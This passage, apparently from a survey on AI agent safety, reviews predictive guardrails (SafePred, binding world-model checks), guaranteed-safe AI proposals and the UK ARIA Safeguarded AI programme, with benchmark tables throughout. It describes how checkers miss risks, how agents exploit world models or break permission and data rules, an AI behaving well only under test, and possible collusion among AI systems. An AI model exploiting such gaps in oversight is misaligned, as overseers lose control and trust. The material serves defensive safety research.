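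Repeated checks also give bad actions more chances to pass, which is another form of model exploitation. If a model wrongly approves 20% of bad purchases and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases in turn has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one approved.

### Agents that seldom ask and often misread the answer

Even a perfect prediction is useless to an agent that doesn't ask for it or doesn't understand it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) reported tests of nine models that can process both images and text. Each could simulate an action before taking it, in tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in or pushing boxes into place. The "world model" was an exact copy of the environment, so it made no prediction errors.

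All the models except the GPT-5 models nevertheless did worse on average when they had access to the simulation. Across all the tests, which also included questions about images, some models consulted the simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Within the GPT series, larger models consulted the simulation less often than smaller ones. Qian and colleagues trace most of the harm to poorly framed requests, misread results and failures to turn a prediction into a sensible next action.

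### SafePred, a guardrail that looks ahead

A predictive guardrail checks every action an agent proposes, whether or not the agent asks for a check, and blocks those predicted to cause harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate computers. In its main example, a user asks an agent to set up a Python project, and the agent changes the computer's own Python version instead of creating a separate environment. The project now runs, but other programs that need the old version break, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the current screen would probably allow the change.

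SafePred works as follows:

1. A language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules and adds a general one, that actions must serve the user's task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives the current screen as text, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps.
3. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and describes the action's likely effect on the rest of the task, such as damage that the agent couldn't undo.
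4. It lists the rules that these results would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

SafePred writes a single description of the distant future instead of predicting a long chain of screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such rollouts unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere. This avoids compounding error, but the description can still be wrong.

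Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop programs and includes attacks and the agent's own mistakes. WASP consists of attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules and the percentage it completed.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules kept | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, rules kept | WASP, completed |
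|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard, which doesn't predict | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

The agent was safer and completed more tasks with SafePred. But it used nearly twice as many tokens as an agent without a guardrail, and latency roughly tripled.

The evidence that SafePred foresees distant harm is weaker than these totals suggest. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without any guardrail. With SafePred, it followed the rules in all 44. It also did so with safety instructions in the prompt, but then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks, the same as its overall rate, but their other figures imply 11 completed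 tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

SafePred was also only slightly better than HarmonyGuard at judging individual actions. It correctly labelled 90.6% of recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the advice it gives after blocking an action, which helps the agent find another way to finish the task.

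### Optional advice and binding checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, published in November 2026, examined what such predictions contribute. They compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- With optional advice, it can ask a world model about a proposed action and then decide for itself.
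- With a binding check, the world model assesses each eligible action before it takes effect. If the check blocks the action, the agent has to propose a new one, which goes through the same check.

The environment's own permissions and restrictions applied in all three settings. The researchers used four language models as agents and, in the main tests, had the same model make the predictions.

For digital work, they used a benchmark from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It contains 210 tasks from fields such as finance, health care and office work. Hidden logs record which tools, files and information the agents use, and a program compares the logs with rules that the agents can't inspect. The safety score therefore reflects the agents' actions during the task as well as its outcome. The table shows the safety and completion scores, each out of 100.

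| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The binding check raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It also noticeably lowered task completion for GPT-5.6-Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash. Optional advice made little difference to safety. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three baselines without predictions.

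The evidence for the title's warning comes more from the other environment, IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. There, the binding check raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The share fell by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points for the other three models. Completing a task was also a poor sign of safety. Without predictions, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of the household tasks, but only 27.5% of its runs were confirmed as both successful and safe.

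The binding check increased average token use across the models from about 135,000 to 850,000 per digital task, a factor of 6.3. The factor was 3.2 in the household tasks. Each blocked action requires a new proposal and another prediction, and the model has to reread the history and the rules each time.

Results from the optional setting confirm Qian and colleagues' findings with newer models. Agents asked the world model for advice in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and in at most 16% of the household tasks, where GPT-5.6-Terra never asked. In the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but for every model, at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In one case, the world model found no violation when an agent was about to file a compliance report, but the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule after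 the agent filed it.

### Risks hidden behind good accuracy

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven models the start of a recorded task and a proposed action, and asked whether that action or a specific later one would break a safety rule. The predictions covered up to six actions in digital work and three in household tasks.

Many models had good overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risks. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags four of these along with two harmless ones, it judges 92 actions correctly but misses six of the ten risks. A model that never flagged anything would still be 90% accurate. Recall, the share of risky actions that a model detects, is a more useful measure for a guardrail, and in this example it is only 40%.

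Recall often fell sharply after the first action, even when overall accuracy hardly changed. The models also became worse at identifying which rule an action would break. The decline wasn't steady for every model, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it judged later actions directly. Part of the difficulty is probably that the predictor must also predict the agent's choices. To estimate the risk of the fourth action, it first has to predict the second, third and fourth actions, much as a model of Diplomacy has to predict the other players' orders.

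These tests used ordinary mistakes, not attacks on the predictor. Deliberate deception can make such models far less reliable. In July 2026, researchers at TU Berlin and the research institute BIFOLD reported wrong predictions in up to 95% of cases in some categories.

### When the prediction's content hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions behind the binding check to test whether agents used them. The table shows the scores for Qwen3.5-27B in digital work.

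| What the agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgment and advice reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score further. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't use the predictions faithfully, but this test kept the original judgment of whether the action was risky, so the check could still block the right actions. The result shows that a valid explanation mattered little for safety, but it doesn't show that the prediction mattered little. The explanation did help the agent finish its work, as completion fell by more than ten points without it.

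When the model's safety judgment was reversed, the check blocked actions that the model considered safe, so the agent completed very little and had few opportunities to break a rule. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the agent scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. This result is more informative about the safety score than about the predictions. Any guardrail can look safe if it stops nearly all work, so the two scores are meaningful only together.

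The sandbox ran each action in a separate copy and used the real result instead of a prediction, but violations remained. Gemini-3.7-Flash gained most, with a safety score of 82.4 compared with 72.2 for the ordinary binding check. Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash scored slightly lower with the sandbox than with ordinary predictions. A sandbox test covers a single action and only the rules that the program can check in the copy. It can confirm that opening a customer's file is allowed, but the agent may still reveal the contents two steps later.

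In one household task, the binding check correctly blocked a dangerous action but allowed it on the second attempt. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check's output included advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow anyone to switch off that strip. When the agent proposed pouring again, the danger was unchanged, but the world model's risk estimate was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though its output included the fact that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

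### Several agents and a shared checker

The digital benchmark has single-agent and multi-agent versions. Liu and colleagues found that teams of agents broke more rules than single agents did. The score for using only permitted tools fell from 91 to 64 out of 100, and the score for opening only permitted files and records fell from 85 to 63, probably in part because teams take more steps and have more complicated permissions. The agents usually sent messages to permitted recipients but included information that the recipients weren't supposed to have. Across the systems tested, more than half of the agents in a typical task broke at least one rule, so removing one bad member wouldn't have solved the problem.

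Zhao and colleagues don't specify which version they used, though one of their scores averages over several roles, which suggests a team. Either way, their binding check and SafePred both assess one agent's proposed action at a time. A good score in these tests is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail would catch harm that arises only from a combination of actions, as with the two payments from one account.

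A team may also use the same language model for acting and checking, which makes the check less effective if the model makes the same mistakes in both roles. Suppose agents propose harmful actions in 10 of 100 tasks and a checker misses 30% of harmful actions. About three harmful actions get through if the checker's errors are independent of the agents', but all ten do if it overlooks exactly what the agents overlooked.

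The only direct comparison in Zhao and colleagues' study doesn't show that a check is less effective when the agent and checker share a model. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, a binding check by the same model raised the safety score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 points for a check by Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 for one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each measured against its own baseline. But the three checkers may differ in how well they predict and how readily they block actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a model. Testing for correlated errors would require counting how often the checker misses the same risks the agent missed.

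Even a small failure rate makes at least one failure likely in a large group. If 100 agents each carry out one task, and each has a 99% chance of following the rules, as in SafePred's best result, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks them. This assumes that failures are independent. If all the agents use the same checker and it applies a rule incorrectly, many could break that rule at around the same time.

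For actions inside a single computer system, a sandbox could also test combinations. Suppose one agent wants to delete a backup because the original file exists, while another wants to delete the original because the backup exists. Each deletion passes when tested alone. If a program runs both in the same sandbox before allowing either, it will find neither file left. The program also has to test different orders, since one agent may need to finish copying records before another deletes them. Five waiting actions can run in 120 different orders, so testing every order soon takes a lot of computation unless the program can identify which actions affect one another.

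## Proposals to approve actions only when a world model bounds the harm

Some researchers want AI systems in general to be allowed to act only if a world model shows that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. This standard would be comparable to a mathematical proof about software, which can cover every possible order of actions, whereas a sandbox shows only what happens in the runs it tries. For example, programmers can prove that a storage system never deletes the last copy of a file, whatever the agents request.

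Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests also apply only to conditions like those in the test. If people start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars, a million past miles without an accident are weak evidence of future safety. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The paper compares relying on tests with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

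A proof based on a world model could cover situations that nobody has tested. Developers would also have to state their assumptions, which regulators and the public could then challenge. Nobody would have to understand or trust the AI that proposes the actions, because the guarantee comes from the check.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as having three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Each part has its own scale, which runs up to 5 for the world model, 7 for the specification and 10 for the verifier. The table shows three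 levels from each scale.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proven to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
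| Verifier | 1: informal tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a proven upper bound on the probability of failure |

Most learned world models, including Dreamer 4 and MIRA, would be at level 1, because people can't read from the network what it has learned. A strong guarantee also requires a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, developers know how much of the range of possible situations a finite test did not cover. At level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read. A longer proof can be just as reliable, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that was extremely hard to find.

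### One action through the check

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead.

1. The driving software proposes to keep the same speed for one more second.
2. According to the world model, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, and the pedestrian may step into the road at any moment.
3. The specification requires the car to be able to stop before it reaches the pedestrian.
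4. The verifier adds the 10 metres that the car covers in the next second to its longest stopping distance, v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. The total is 20 metres, so the verifier approves the action. At 12 metres per second the total would be 26.4 metres, and the verifier would reject it.
5. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the car to a safe state.

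This is a small proof, because it covers every moment the pedestrian might step out and every braking strength the model allows. But if the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 26.7 metres to stop. The car then hits the pedestrian, even though the proof is still correct for the model. The monitor and backup, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in their driving example, help only if the car detects the ice before it has to brake harder than the ice allows.

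### Keeping several theories of the world

A verifier could keep several world models instead of relying on one, and judge each action by the plausible model that predicts the most harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach. If one of the models is correct, the highest risk estimate among them can't be too low, even if the verifier doesn't know which model is correct. But using the highest estimate from all the models could block nearly every action, so the method excludes models that fit the evidence badly.

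Each theory starts with a prior probability. Its weight after some observations, the posterior probability, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1. It then blocks an action if any theory it kept gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

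Suppose a robot plans to lift a crate near a worker. The theory that the crate is sound has a weight of 70% and predicts a 0.1% chance of injury. The theory that the crate is heavier than its label has a weight of 25% and predicts a 2% chance. The theory that its bottom is rotten has a weight of 5% and predicts a 60% chance. The weighted average is 3.6%, so a guardrail that averaged the theories would allow the lift if the limit were 5%, while the cautious guardrail's decision would depend on α.

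| α | Theories kept | Highest predicted risk | Decision at a 5% limit | Probability that the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sound | 0.1% | Lift | At least 10% |
| 0.1 | Sound, heavy | 2% | Lift | At least 70% |
| 0.04 | Sound, heavy, rotten | 60% | Block | At least 88% |

The last column comes from a theorem by Bengio and colleagues. If the true theory has prior probability p, the guardrail keeps it at every step with probability at least 1 − α/p, and the highest predicted risk is then at least as large as the true risk. The figures assume that each theory has a prior of one third.

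If the weights are right, about 5 of every 100 such crates have rotten bottoms. Lifting all 100 would cause three or four injuries, about three of them from the rotten crates. Setting α to 0.04 prevents the injuries but also stops the robot from lifting the other 95 crates, which it could have lifted at a risk of 2% or less. More evidence can let the robot lift more of them. Suppose the robot tilts a crate and hears no cracking, which has a 20% chance if the bottom is rotten and an 80% chance otherwise. The weight of the rotten-bottom theory then falls from 5% to 1.3%, so the guardrail drops the theory and the robot can lift the crate.

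The bound requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. Kalai and Lehrer's result about players who learn to predict each other needs a similar condition, and Nachbar's objection to it applies here when other actors adapt to the agent. A longer list is more likely to include the truth but also makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, a 99% guarantee requires α below 0.00000001, so even a theory with a tiny weight can block an action.

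Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories of how it pays. Any reward above a certain size made the machine explode and ended the game, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, so this simple test showed no clear advantage for the cautious method.

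The risk allowed for each action also accumulates when an agent acts many times. With a limit of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Built-in limits and separate roles

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building the limits into the agent's planner. The agent uses a learned world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A module that training can't change computes part of this cost, and a trained critic estimates later costs. Designers can add guardrails as further costs or constraints, for example on moving a knife quickly near a person.

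The agent then looks for a plan that satisfies both its task and the guardrails, so it wastes less effort on plans that a separate checker would reject. However, LeCun's design includes no proof that the predictions are accurate. If the model misses a person standing behind the robot, it predicts little harm and the guardrail has no effect. Model exploitation can even draw the search towards such plans. The design treats other agents as part of the environment. Variables for what the agent can't foresee can represent their possible choices, but the world model still has to learn which choices are likely.

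Eric Drexler's open agency model (2023) instead divides the work among separate systems. Some AI systems propose plans and others assess them. People then choose a plan, and other systems carry out its parts as limited tasks under supervision. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Drexler with the idea of separating specification, problem-solving and checking.

Drexler's model therefore normally involves a group of AI systems, and the main danger is that a checker approves a bad plan. Drexler has argued that AI systems with different training, information and tasks would find it hard to collude. These differences also make shared mistakes less likely.

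In the example of two agents with a shared account, a check that accounts for any payment the other agent might make has to block every payment. But if each agent is proven to stay within an allowance of 50, the two proofs together rule out an overdraft. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such compositional proofs, which combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole system. The bound by Bengio and colleagues applies to one proposed action in a given context, so it covers a combination of actions only if that context includes the other agents' pending actions.

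### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, is spending £59 million on a programme to develop such guarantees. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check the actions of other AI systems against mathematical models. The first call for applications, archived on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, mentions energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

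In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The agency moved the money to tools for people and AI agents to write models, specify safety rules and check proofs. The tools are also meant to help people audit systems of several agents.

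ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a technical reason and also a political one, which is that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. In January, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted Dalrymple as doubting that the science of reliable AI would arrive in time and recommending efforts to limit the damage instead. ARIA made these changes before any full test of a gatekeeper, so they aren't evidence that the idea fails technically.

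By December 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its web page. Their targets include code on millions of Android phones and software that contains AI agents. The page also describes a pharmaceutical supply chain team that had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes. The page reports no measured safety guarantee for an AI system that controls a physical process.

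The best demonstration that Ammann cites is older and concerns ordinary software. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers installed formally verified components, including the operating system core seL4, in real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA's new projects should produce similar evidence, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a central team that will attack each verified system.

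### Objections and replies

The icy road illustrates the most basic objection, which is that a proof applies only to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps, this lower bound is 99% if ε is 0.01%, but only 37% if ε is 1%. However, establishing ε usually requires the kind of testing that the proof was supposed to improve on. The training logs of StarCraft teams, for example, gave no usable bound on ε.

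Supporters of these proposals point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a stated model to an unstated one, but it doesn't make the model accurate. Supporters also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful result of the action it approves. The attacker's model may also be impossible to audit.

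Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, which the proofs didn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extending the proofs to the hardware, including components that reliably reveal tampering. But even a perfect model of physics couldn't answer some questions by itself. To predict whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, it would also need facts about human cells that physical laws don't include.

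A second difficulty is that harm is hard to define, and a planner can exploit a measurable substitute for it much as it exploits a learned reward. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several specifications at once and having AI systems search for cases where the specifications conflict. They also propose defining safety for the whole system when it is hard to define for a part. For instance, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to define than "the camera software recognises every pedestrian". They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

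Ammann describes specifications that limit how much an action may raise the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming an agent for dangers it didn't create, but doing nothing isn't always harmless. In San Francisco, for example, robotaxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as doing nothing for a car that is already moving.

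Human behaviour is harder to model than a car's brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the action to be safe for all of them, as in the pedestrian example. But the car in that example would have to slow to 3.7 metres per second by the time it was 5 metres from the pedestrian, and it could never pass. To let the car pass, engineers have to exclude some behaviour, such as jumping in front of it at the last moment, and the guarantee then depends on people not doing that.

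The problem is worse with opponents who adapt. Hardly any trade is provably safe if a trading agent's world model allows for anything other traders might do. But if the model allows only for their usual behaviour, a rival AI system can look for actions it leaves out. Ammann accepts that for complex subjects such as epidemics, climate and the economy, verification may have to aim for consistent models instead of provably correct ones.

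Checking can also take too much work. Ammann acknowledges that the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with the software's size. Under the programme, AI agents would do most of this work. An agent can train a neural network as a certificate instead of producing a full proof. A classic certificate for a power grid is an energy-like function that always decreases after a disturbance, which shows that the grid will settle down again. Such a function may be hard to find, but it is much easier to check.

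Developers could reuse specifications and tools, so later systems would take less work to verify. Bengio and colleagues' method also requires calculating the weights of all the theories, which is usually impractical. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights, but warn that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, which would reintroduce model exploitation in the check itself.

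### Narrow domains with known rules

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that guarantees can be useful long before anyone can model the whole world. Engineers already prove that some aircraft controllers and robots stay within safe limits. Other targets include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesizers that can't produce certain pathogens. Dalrymple suggested using ARIA's tools to build a verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids and water systems.

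This reply is the most convincing, because the rules in such domains are known or can be written by the designers, but the guarantee still has to be narrow. A DNA synthesizer can provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but refusing every harmful sequence would require a reliable model of biology. The guarantee also covers only that machine, so an AI agent with access to an unrestricted one could still use it to make the sequence.

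Narrow guarantees can still cover large groups of agents. A bank's ledger follows exact rules, so programmers could prove that it rejects any payment that would overdraw an account, however many agents submit payments and in whatever order. The two agents with the shared account could then avoid an overdraft without predicting each other's actions, though the guarantee wouldn't stop either of them from paying a fraudster.
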